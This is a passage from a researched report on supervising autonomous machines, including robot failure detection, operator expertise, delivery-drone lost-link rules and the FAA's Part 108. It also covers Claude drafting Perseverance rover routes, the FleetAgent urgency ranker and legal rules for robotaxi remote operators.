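Both detectors need recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does without them by looking for two warning signs. One is an internal state far from anything in the training data. The other is repeated disagreement between successive plans. These models plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and plan again, so the unused end of each plan overlaps with the start of the next. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble.

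Results varied widely by task and model. The combined detector scored a perfect 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for another on a task with cups. Unusual states aren't always failures, and a new task will look unusual even when it is going well. A robot can also misread a familiar-looking scene and follow a steady plan based on that mistake, much as Cruise's car did when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Such a plan could pass both checks.

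### Whether the operator can help

Detecting trouble gives the robot an estimate of p. The rule also needs q, the chance that the operator gets it wrong, which depends on who is on duty. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) tested 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some background in robotics or AI, and five who were experienced. Each watched a recorded robot explore four simulated tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered as a result.

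Novices stepped in earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help.

Novices were also about as confident in their decisions as the experienced operators, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the intermediate group rated its confidence at 4.2. A company therefore can't rely on operators to say when a problem is beyond their ability. Most participants, novices especially, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to spot the problem themselves. The differences between groups are tentative because there were only five experienced operators and one intervention per tunnel. The choice of tunnel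 affected the result much more than the operator's expertise did.

The same research group used data from this work to train a robot to decide when to ask for help. The learned policy considers the robot's recent progress and a map of its surroundings. During training, the policy also had to predict how far the robot would get alone and how much a person's help would achieve. Training rewarded the robot for covering new ground and for requests that led to progress, and penalized needless requests.

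To test the policy, the researchers had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors while also checking pictures of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with a fixed rule, and one with the learned policy. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in ten seconds.

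| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, and interrupted people 37% less. Multiplying the averages suggests that the policy mainly cut useless alerts, from about nine a session to four, while useful ones fell only from eight to seven. The time from an alert to recovery also fell from 14 seconds to 11, but that difference could be due to chance.

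Novices achieved little in the tunnels, yet a mostly novice group did well with Spot, possibly because the learned policy chose moments when help was likely to work. The participants could also step in repeatedly, so one badly placed point mattered less. Jiang and colleagues tested only one kind of task in one place, and their records don't show which kinds of failure the policy handled well.

### Two people and twelve robots

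Both of those studies gave each operator a single robot. When several robots need help at once, the ask-or-act rule can also set the order, starting with the robot for which each minute of the operator's time prevents the most expected damage. Suppose one robot has a 50% chance of dropping a $10 bottle and needs one minute of help, while another has a 5% chance of spilling a $1,000 sample and needs two. Helping the first saves an expected $5 a minute and helping the second saves $25, so the second should go first even though it is less likely to fail.

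Fleet-DAgger, a method from 2022, addresses both how to share human supervisors among robots and how to train the robots. Robots that run the same software share a few supervisors, and each correction a supervisor makes becomes training data for the whole fleet. If the training works, the robots need fewer corrections, so the same people can supervise more robots.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervise twelve robot arms. A floor operator walks among the robots, presses a key when one is about to fail, and resets the scene after each attempt. The other person stays in one place and takes over the failing robot with a virtual-reality headset. Training someone to do this second job well can take months, so the laboratory doesn't want that person to spend time walking between robots and picking up test tubes.

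In HELP, a person usually notices the problem. Each time the floor operator presses the key, the system saves the robot's camera data as an example of when a takeover was needed. A separate model learns from these examples to request takeovers by itself.

HELP also trains the robots on the corrections and on recordings of their unaided attempts. A robot that drops a beaker, picks it up and finishes the job has succeeded, but copying the whole recording would teach it to drop beakers. HELP therefore uses another AI model to cut each recording into pieces, keeping those that show progress or recovery and discarding those that show idling or the mistake.

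The researchers also trained robots on the same number of human corrections but without the saved pieces, to measure how much the pieces helped. Three tasks had two rounds of training, and the stirrer task had one.

| Task | Success before | Success after HELP | Last round with corrections only | Tasks completed per hour, before and after HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 60% | 10 → 42 |
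| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 60% | 13 → 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 70% | 14 → 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and place it on a stirrer | 55% | 90% | 70% | 66 → 112 |

These gains are large, but every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per result. In the three longer tasks, successful attempts slowed down after the first round and sped up after the second. The robots seem to have learned first to recover from mistakes and later to avoid them. The refrigerator task alone took 201 corrections in the first round and 242 in the second.

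The figures show that HELP makes better use of each correction, but Zhai and colleagues tested only one staffing level, two people for twelve robots, so they can't tell whether it is the right one. Six robots per person is near the low end of the estimates for Telexistence's shop robots, and one of HELP's two people has to be in the room. As the robots improve, fewer people might be enough, but somebody would still have to reset the scenes during training.

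When a robot learns from interventions, a failure that neither the floor operator nor the takeover model detects goes uncorrected. It can persist through many rounds of training while the failures people see become rarer. Retraining also changes how the robot behaves, so a failure detector calibrated on the old version may no longer have the right threshold. Developers can recalibrate quickly, since VLA-TuG's calibration takes a fraction of a second, but they first need new recordings of the retrained robot's successes and failures.

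### Rare events in public places

All these experiments cover failures common enough to appear in a few hundred attempts. The worst failures in public are much rarer. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would almost certainly not appear in a small study, but it would occur about four times a week in a fleet that drives as far as Waymo's did in February 2026.

The 20 people who supervised Spot spent a combined 200 minutes with the learned policy. That is too little time to rule out a rate of serious accidents that no city would accept, even if none occurred in the study. If serious accidents happened at random at a rate of 0.9 an hour, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 minutes.

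Conformal prediction has the same limit. With N labelled situations, the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 1 / (N + 1), or about one in 400 for a calibration set like KnowNo's. At that target, the cut-off is the highest of the 400 scores, so the robot would keep almost every option and ask for help nearly all the time. To guarantee at most one error in a million, developers would need 999,999 labelled situations. At a rate of 400 every hour and a half, labelling them would take about 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. The guarantee would still apply only to situations like those in the set.

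A simulator can produce millions of attempts cheaply, but they include only the kinds of problems its designers put in. The four tunnels had narrow passages, dead ends and slopes because the researchers knew that robots get stuck there. Before October 2023, few designers would have thought to simulate a crash like Cruise's. Adding such a crash afterwards is still worthwhile, because engineers can check that the new software handles it, but it can't prevent the first injury.

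Small user studies also make the operator's job easier than it is in real deployments. Participants know that the robot will need them within minutes, whereas an operator who has answered hundreds of routine questions on a night shift may be slower to recognise an important one. The studies with Spot and the tunnels gave each person only one robot, so they couldn't test what happens when an earthquake makes a hundred robots ask for help at once.

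## Delivery drones supervised many at a time

A delivery drone can't wait in place for help the way a robot stuck in a tunnel can, because hovering drains its battery and switching off its motors would drop it on whatever is below. A car reaches a minimal risk condition by stopping, though perhaps in a bad place, but a drone has to land. Before takeoff, it therefore needs a plan for what to do if it loses contact.

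Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, delivers packages with a seven-kilogram drone called the Hummingbird. It takes off vertically, then flies forward like an aeroplane at up to 68 knots, or 35 metres a second. Zipline began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda. Its first drone, a small aeroplane, can't hover, so it has to circle while it waits, and it carries a parachute for emergencies. Zipline's newer model can hover.

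### What the supervisor sees and can order

The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, let each pilot in one group at Wing fly up to 50 drones at once. Staff planned each route as a series of points, which the drone followed automatically. The pilot's screen had to show every drone's position, altitude, direction, speed and battery condition, and the strength of its radio and navigation signals. An alarm had to alert the pilot if a drone lost its link, left its permitted area or began to perform badly.

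The control station also needed automated emergency actions, such as holding position, descending or returning to the launch site. The pilot could fly a drone by hand if necessary. A drone exemption that Rupprecht Law reproduces describes a similar job, in which the pilot sends commands through a ground station, monitors the aircraft's systems and handles emergencies.

Unlike a Waymo agent, whose advice the car can reject, Wing's pilot has final authority over the drone. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Hummingbird requires Wing to show in tests that the pilot can override any preprogrammed action to resolve a potentially unsafe situation. The override is useful only while the radio link works and the pilot has information the drone lacks.

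### A lost link, step by step

Suppose a drone loses its link five kilometres from base with six minutes of battery left. It flies at the Hummingbird's top cruising speed. The distance and remaining battery time are assumptions.

| Step | Still air | Headwind of 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the link has gone | 3 s | 3 s |
| Hold while a timer runs | 30 s | 30 s |
| Fly the preset route home | 143 s | 250 s |
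| Land | 30 s | 30 s |
| Battery time left over | 154 s | 47 s |

The drone's software detects a lost link when messages stop arriving. A gradually weakening link is more awkward than a sudden loss, because the drone may still report its position after it has stopped receiving commands. The screen then looks normal, and the pilot may wrongly believe that commands will still work. The FAA requires Wing to define in the flight manual the link quality below which the pilot can no longer count on controlling the drone. Below that level, either the drone's design or an operating limit must prevent take-off.

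A timer gives a brief dropout time to end. Without one, the drone would go home at every dropout and deliver very little. But a long wait drains the battery. With a 90-second timer and the same headwind, the drone in the example would run out of power 13 seconds before it finished landing. The real shortfall would be larger, because hovering takes more power than forward flight. The FAA wants the Hummingbird's preset action to begin automatically and immediately, so a timer seems to be allowed only if holding is part of that action.

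The drone then flies its preset route. Staff chose the route before take-off, so it may not account for a newly arrived crane or helicopter, and the pilot can no longer steer the drone around them. If interference has blocked satellite navigation as well as the radio link, the drone may be unable to determine its position. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that lost links had led to "flyaways", in which a drone leaves its area out of control. The union asked for a written account of every action the drone was programmed to take, down to the last fallback. The FAA replied that its criteria already covered this, because Wing must list the preset actions in the flight manual and test them. The union was right to ask about the later steps, since the first fallback can fail. Wing's 50-drone waiver dealt with this by requiring each drone to have an independent system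 that could bring it down safely inside the approved area if the main controls failed.

Landing can go wrong if many drones return at the same time. If a network failure sent 20 drones to a single pad, and each took 30 seconds to land, the last would wait nearly ten minutes. A drone that can't wait that long has to land somewhere else, perhaps near people.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to count such landings as failures in flight tests if the drone had chosen a safer spot. The FAA accepted that landing at an unplanned site might be safer, but refused because the test measures how reliably the drone completes its flights. Smith would probably approve, since he objects to treating any stop a robotaxi can manage as a success.

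If the link comes back during the return, it must be clear whether the pilot or the software controls the drone. A pilot who orders the drone to continue its delivery, without noticing that it has already used the battery reserve for that trip, could cause a forced landing when the drone would otherwise have returned safely. The FAA requires Wing to demonstrate that the pilot can regain command after a lost link, but the pilot still has to judge whether to do so.

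### How many drones one person can supervise

Wing planned for one pilot to supervise up to 20 Hummingbird drones. The waiver's higher limit of 50 applied only in areas closed to outsiders, generally below 200 feet, and expired in August 2025. That limit doesn't show that one person can safely supervise 50 deliveries over people's homes.

At either ratio, the pilot depends on alarms. A pilot who looked at each of 50 drones for two seconds would return to the first after 100 seconds, when it could have flown 3.5 kilometres. So the pilot could easily miss a problem that triggers no alarm, despite being responsible for every drone throughout its flight.

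Emergencies, more than routine work, limit how many drones one pilot can supervise. If a thunderstorm forced the pilot to choose a landing place for each drone, and each choice took 20 seconds, the last of 20 drones would wait over six minutes and the last of 50 over 16. A small battery-powered drone may not have that long. The pilot therefore needs a single command that sends every drone home or to a safe landing place, and each drone must be able to carry it out without further help. One pilot could plausibly supervise many drones because each can finish its flight alone, but relying on the same software for all of them could be dangerous if that software is wrong.

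### Two Amazon drones that shut down in the air

Some software errors leave a supervisor no time to act. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The NTSB investigated. The drones used lidar, a laser sensor, to measure their height. After a software update, the lidar gave false readings in the rain. The software then registered each drone as landed and cut power to its propellers while it was about 200 feet up.

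A fall from that height takes about three and a half seconds, so even a supervisor watching only one drone would almost certainly have reacted too late. An order to return is also useless once the propellers have stopped.

Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025, changed the software and resumed that spring. Bloomberg reported that the company's previous model had switches on its legs that confirmed contact with the ground, and that the MK30 did not. Amazon disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes. Still, a drone that needs two independent signs of a landing before it stops its propellers is much less likely to stop them in midair. A broken switch could leave the propellers spinning on the ground, but that seems less dangerous than a falling drone. The FAA's Hummingbird criteria require a design that guards against ending a flight unintentionally, whether through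 a malfunction or a person's mistake.

### The FAA's proposed Part 108

American companies need waivers or exemptions to fly delivery drones beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. Congress had given the agency 16 months from the proposal to finish the rule. On 10 July 2026 the final text went to the White House office that reviews regulations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The deadline passed on 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

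The FAA's proposal would not assign a pilot to each aircraft. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), companies that need a full operating certificate would fill two new roles. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and *flight coordinators* would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

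The proposal would require more of the automation instead. Drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. Companies would need adequate radio coverage and a procedure for lost contact. They would also have to report unplanned landings and losses of communication. Those reports could be valuable because they would include many incidents that ended without a crash. Comparable figures on failed or difficult remote help are mostly missing for robotaxis.

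Under the FAA's proposal, a coordinator could have no more drones than he or she could safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. The FAA did not propose a fixed number per coordinator. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a limit of 100 drones for a delivery company with a simple permit, but that limit applies to the company as a whole. A company that tested its coordinators only in routine conditions might justify 50 drones each, but testing them in a sudden storm might lead it to settle on far fewer.

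Many operators object to losing manual control. Coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems, and critics told the FAA that this effectively rules out traditional piloting, according to DLA Piper (2025). The FAA has the better argument for large fleets, because a coordinator who steers one drone by hand can't watch the other 19 closely. But an order to return relies on the drone's own software, which may have failed. An independent parachute or shutdown system, like the one in Wing's waiver, would then help more than manual control.

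DroneUp, a drone company, opposes abolishing the remote pilot role for a different reason. It thinks "flight coordinator" is too vague a title for a safety job, and wants to keep the training and accountability that aviation has built up over decades. A pilot certificate wouldn't by itself make someone good at supervising 20 aircraft, since ordinary pilots fly one at a time. Dropping the certificate is still a risk if companies can then decide how much training is enough.

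The most disputed part of the proposal concerns aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Their pilots would have to give way to drones in some places, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Drones that detect only broadcasting aircraft could fail silently, flying towards a small aeroplane without slowing down or alerting anyone. The aeroplane's pilot would have to spot a drone that might be as small as a large bird. Ryan reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. That would be safer but would need heavier or more expensive sensors. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026 in its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

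### What robotaxi companies could learn from drones

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in IEEE Spectrum in March 2026 that robotaxi companies are repeating the US military's early mistakes with drones. As a doctoral student, she had studied drone operators at work in their trailers. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her five lessons on delay, badly designed controls, workload, training and plans for lost contact.

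To illustrate the problem of delay, Cummings cites a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow on the video but had already turned red. She recommends basing Waymo's agents somewhere closer than the Philippines. This would save about a fifth of a second per round trip, according to Waymo's figures. If the operator took two seconds to decide, the total would fall only from 2.5 seconds to 2.3, and the light could still change in that time. It would help more if the car discarded answers that arrived too late, or didn't send questions about traffic lights that were about to change.

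Cummings makes a stronger point about how poorly designed controls mislead operators. Military operators once shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. She also says "mode confusion", in which people lose track of what the machine is doing, contributed to a shuttle bus crash in Orlando. She thinks the video game controllers that some shuttle companies use encourage this confusion. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that she had seen the same problem in the Navy: "You're not sure who's in control." Her point applies directly to Tesla's remote drivers. Waymo's agents don't steer, but poor design, such as the two-part school bus question in Austin, can mislead them too.

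Cummings found that supervisors of several drones could be overwhelmed in a crisis and bored the rest of the time. San Francisco's blackout similarly overwhelmed Waymo's agents. Boredom may be less of a problem for these agents, because they wait for requests and don't have to watch a screen for hours in case something happens.

Cummings objects that no regulations set qualifications for the people who supervise robotaxis remotely. The military changed its training once it understood what drone operators needed to know. Waymo replies that its agents retrain every six months. The FAA's proposed Part 108 complicates her comparison with aviation because it would drop the pilot's certificate requirement for people who supervise drones.

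The comparison with cars is weakest when a vehicle loses contact with its operator. A military drone that loses its link can fly itself to a safe area or land. Cummings told The Deep View that robots are far easier to build for the sky than for the ground because the "third dimension of height gives you extra risk protection". A drone can usually climb over an obstacle and fly home through nearly empty air, while a car has to get through traffic and may find no space at the nearest kerb. A car can stop without falling, but cars that stopped in Wuhan left passengers stranded on fast roads.

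Robotaxi companies could still copy the preparation by having each car keep an up-to-date list of stopping places along its route and drive to the nearest one if it lost contact. They could also copy the rule that stops a Hummingbird from taking off with a poor link, by refusing new trips when the network or the remote staff fell below a set standard, as both could in a blackout.

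## AI models as remote operators: a Mars rover and car fleets

NASA's Perseverance rover never has live contact with its operator. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel the 362 million kilometres between Earth and Mars. If an operator saw a dangerous rock in the rover's latest picture and ordered it to stop, the order would arrive about 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its usual 93 metres an hour, the rover would have driven about another 62 metres by then.

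In December 2025, an AI model did part of the operators' job for two of the rover's drives. Researchers and at least one robotaxi company have also worked on AI models that would help look after cars.

### How Perseverance drives

The rover's operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California plan each drive in advance as a string of *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Is Breaking Records*, rover driver Tyler Del Sesto explains that people give the rover specific stops and trust it to avoid the hazards between them.

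The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, maps the ground from pairs of camera pictures. It steers around rocks, steep slopes and any areas the planners have marked as forbidden. The rover also compares successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved, since its wheels can slip. If the wheels slip too much, or the measurement keeps failing, the rover stops and the planners have to work out what to do.

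*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of Perseverance's driving has been autonomous. However, its breakdown of the first 42 kilometres shows that the rover steered around hazards by itself for 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth, regardless of what its cameras showed. The higher figure probably includes stretches where AutoNav examined the ground without choosing the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes AutoNav as having "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. The 75% is the better measure of how much the rover steers itself. Gohd (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover breaks interplanetary driving record*, reported that by October 2026 Perseverance had passed Opportunity's 45 kilometres and driven further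 than any other rover.

When the rover stops, it can take days to get going again. In November 2024 it reached a 75-metre stretch of ground so featureless that the software couldn't match one picture with the next, and two drives ended early. For the third drive, on 3 December, the planners switched off the usual rule and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without progress, and the ground had proved firm. The measurements failed for another 26 metres and then started working again.

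The planners had relaxed a safety rule to get a stuck robot moving, much as a Waymo agent does when telling a car that a junction is clear. But they had several days to think, and a parked rover doesn't block ambulances the way a stopped car can.

### Two routes drafted by Claude

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, following waypoints drafted by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world.

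JPL's engineers gave Claude detailed orbital pictures, data on the slope of the ground, and information from their years of driving the rover. Claude picked out features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then criticised its own route, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers made only small changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. They also ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, which modelled over 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards along the route.

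The two organisations' accounts differ slightly. JPL says the team created the route without input from human planners, and that Claude used the same imagery and data as those planners do. Anthropic says the drivers made a change to the route and that Claude lacked some pictures. Anthropic's account is more believable because it is more specific and gives the company's own product slightly less credit.

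The drives show that an AI model can draft a route good enough to use after people have checked it, but two drives are too few to show how often it would do so. If the process failed half the time, two successes in a row would still happen one time in four. A safe arrival is also weak evidence that the waypoints were good, since AutoNav would have steered around many of the rocks that a bad route led to. NASA published a useful picture comparing the planned and actual routes for the 10 December drive, but a record of every correction over many drives would be better. Meanwhile, JPL has good reason to keep checking routes, because an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

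Claude also had an easier job than answering a call for help. It planned a route before the rover set off, whereas the planners dealing with the featureless ground had to decide whether switching off a safety rule was worth the risk.

Even so, the engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes. That would help the team, which lost 25 members in the period that Maimone and colleagues cover. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. In August 2026, NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

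### FleetAgent: ranking cars by urgency

A car in traffic can't wait for engineers to review a plan, so an AI model would have to work much faster and with less checking. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, describes an assistant for a fleet's human operators. The assistant monitors all the cars and tells the operators which ones to look at first, but it doesn't answer the cars' questions.

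Each car sends a short message listing nearby lanes and crossings, the position and predicted movement of other road users, and the path it intends to take. A language model in the cloud describes the scene, judges the plan and rates its urgency as 0 if it is safe and efficient, 5 if it is safe but inefficient, and 10 if there is immediate danger. An operator who switches to a car can read the description instead of having to work out the scene alone.

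Such a system could catch some silent failures, like a car driving into a closed lane, without paying people to watch every car. It would also send less data, because each FleetAgent message is 40.5 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a full set of camera pictures. At one message every five seconds, a car would send about 29 megabytes an hour instead of 18 gigabytes.

Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent on recordings of human driving. To create bad plans, they replaced what the driver did with a different manoeuvre, such as speeding up behind another car instead of holding a steady speed. An AI model drafted a reference answer for each scene, which people checked and edited. A score counted as wrong if it was lower than the human-approved score or more than two points higher.

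| Model | What it read | Wrong scores | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact message | 12.1% | 4.4 s |
| GPT-4o | The same data written out as text | 13.6% | 7.5 s |
| GPT-4o | Camera pictures | 15.2% | 5.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (FleetAgent's base model) | The same data written out as text | 15.1% | 8.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Camera pictures | 15.9% | 12.6 s |

FleetAgent was the fastest and most accurate, but the test was probably too easy to show much. Of the 1,982 test scenes, 1,693 used the human driver's real plan, which was presumably safe in nearly every case. If the correct score was between 0 and 2 for all of those and above 2 for all the altered plans, a program that always answered 2 would be wrong only 14.6% of the time, about as often as the general-purpose models. The real scores surely didn't divide that neatly, but the share of dangerous plans that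 FleetAgent missed would be much more informative than the overall error rate.

False alarms could also overwhelm the operators. Waymo might have had roughly 1,200 cars moving at once in February. If FleetAgent checked that many cars every five seconds, it would make 864,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100 raised a false alarm, and each took 30 seconds to dismiss, the false alarms would occupy 72 operators, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. At one in 10,000, they would take up less than one operator's time. Peng and colleagues had no access to a live system, so they couldn't measure how much work false alarms would create or whether the descriptions help operators make better decisions.

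FleetAgent is also too slow for emergencies. It takes 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 30 mph travels 59 metres, and a person then has to read the alert.

FleetAgent's biggest weakness is that all its information about the scene comes from the car's own software. In the 2023 Cruise crash, for example, it would have received the car's wrong position for the injured woman and might well have rated the plan to pull over as safe. It could help more when a car detects a hazard but responds badly, as may have happened at some of the freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered. If the message to FleetAgent had included the cones, the model might have rated a path between them as unsafe.

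### Waymo's patent application

In December 2023 Waymo applied for a patent on a system in which an AI model would answer a car's questions directly. Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for using a Visual Language Model* reproduces the patent examiner's account of the system. A car that runs into an unexpected problem would write a question and send it, along with some of its sensor data, to a remote computer. A *vision-language model*, which can read pictures and text, would answer, and the car would use the answer to plan its next move.

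In the application, a car that isn't confident what an object is could ask a multiple-choice question with two possible answers. A car with a blocked path could offer two ways around the obstacle. A car could also ask whether a passenger had left something behind. While waiting for an answer, the car could pull over or stay where it was, and it could set off if the problem cleared up first.

The multiple-choice version resembles KnowNo, the method for kitchen robots, but KnowNo always adds "an option not listed here". The claims the examiner describes don't require such an option. If a car wrongly decided that a school bus was either a coach or a lorry, and offered only those two answers, the model could only choose a wrong one.

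The examiner rejected all 20 claims in November 2025, and Waymo replied in April 2026. The reasons for the rejection had little to do with whether the system would work. The examiner found that most of the claims covered an abstract idea that a person could carry out with pen and paper. The examiner also called them obvious, partly because an older patent mentions a "VLM", but in that patent the term means "vehicle lifecycle manager", which controls a car's power supply.

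The application is a proposal and doesn't show that Waymo uses such a model. Waymo says its staff provide its remote assistance. The parcel-picking trial was closer to a real test because its AI model answered requests that robot arms had sent, though it worked only from stored pictures.

### When a second opinion helps

A robot that calls an AI operator is getting a second opinion, and its value depends on what happens when the robot is wrong:

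chance both are wrong = chance the robot is wrong × chance the operator is wrong when the robot is

Suppose the robot and the operator are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. If they make identical errors, both are wrong 10% of the time, and the second opinion doesn't help. If the operator repeats half of the robot's errors, both are wrong 5% of the time.

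Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. An AI operator that judges 99% of all traffic scenes correctly may do much worse on the few that a car sends it, because those are the scenes the car's own software could not handle.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. On yes-or-no questions, two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time disagree in 18% of cases, and a company could pass those cases to a person. If the checkers make identical errors, they never disagree, and a company that sees its cars and its AI operator always agree might easily conclude that both are reliable.

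The Perseverance rover finds its position on a map made from orbit, using a fast processor whose memory has become faulty. It therefore repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within ten centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed because of a memory problem, and the next two gave identical positions. Repetition catches memory errors because they vary from run to run, but it can miss an error in the map, which could give the same wrong position every time.

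Claude's review of its own route has the same limit. It could catch a badly placed waypoint, but not ripples that the orbital pictures didn't show clearly. The engineers could catch the ripples because they had pictures from the ground. AutoNav later examined the same ground from a few metres away. These checks were useful because each used different information.

Remote planners and the rover's AutoNav software can still both misjudge loose sand. While Perseverance was climbing out of Jezero Crater, its planners expected one hill to be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. AutoNav couldn't have warned the planners. It judges the shape of the ground, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape alone doesn't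 reveal how soft the soil is or how much the wheels will slip. The rover protected itself by measuring its own slip as it drove.

A car company that wants an AI operator to make different errors from the car's own software could send it camera images instead of the car's interpretation of them, and could choose a model that someone else trained on different data. This would probably help, but both models may still fail on the same rare scene if neither was trained on many examples of it.

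### One AI operator for a whole fleet

An AI operator's clearest advantage is in handling a surge of requests. In the example based on San Francisco's blackout, 800 cars would have sent about 178 requests a minute if none had to wait. If human agents took 30 seconds over each request, it would take 89 of them to keep up. If a model took five seconds, it would take 15 copies, and a company with enough computing power could start them almost at once. The copies would also work as well at four in the morning as at noon. They could not help cars that had lost their connection, as Baidu's probably had in Wuhan.

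But copies of a model also repeat its mistakes. When the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, a colleague looking at the same picture might have answered correctly. If people and a model both got 1% of such questions wrong, the people's errors would be scattered across the city, while the model's might all come from pictures in which low sun hides the bus's flashing lights. Car after car could then drive past the stopped bus at the same place on sunny mornings.

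A company can test an AI model on thousands of past questions before using it, and can correct every copy at once when it finds a fault, which it can't do with a few hundred human operators. An AI operator is therefore most attractive for common questions, which the company can test thoroughly, and riskiest for rare ones that the tests may not include.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the model's mistakes, which is already disputed when the remote staff are human. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help, because a person then takes part in the driving. If a model provides the help instead, no person takes part, and the car and the model look more like two halves of one driving system. That fits Koopman's proposal to hold the manufacturer responsible,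 though the manufacturer might well blame the model's supplier.

On Mars, responsibility stayed clear because JPL's engineers reviewed Claude's route and decided to send it. Robotaxi companies could likewise have a person approve each of the model's answers. But the engineers could study the route while the rover was parked, whereas a human agent with a few seconds to approve an answer about a school bus may do little more than agree with it.

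## What the law requires of remote operators

Suppose a driverless taxi stops near a school bus and asks its remote operator whether children are boarding. The operator wrongly answers "No", and the car drives on and injures a child. A similar incident happened in Austin in January 2026, but nobody was hurt. Who pays for such an injury depends on where it happens. California has detailed rules on the operator's training but no special rule on who pays. In Germany the vehicle's keeper pays even if nobody was at fault, and in Britain an insurer pays.

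### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required driverless car companies to let police, firefighters and dispatchers reach a person quickly. According to AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), each company must staff an emergency telephone line so that a "remote human operator" picks up within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that connects a firefighter standing beside it to an operator within the same time. If officials tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, it must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

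San Francisco's blackout shows why legislators wanted a time limit. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo, which lasted 156 minutes in total. Even if all of them had come within three hours, they would have taken up less than one person's time, and three people answering only the hotline could probably have picked up nearly every call immediately. Since the cars' requests had slowed the hotline, the cheapest way to comply is probably to reserve a few people for it.

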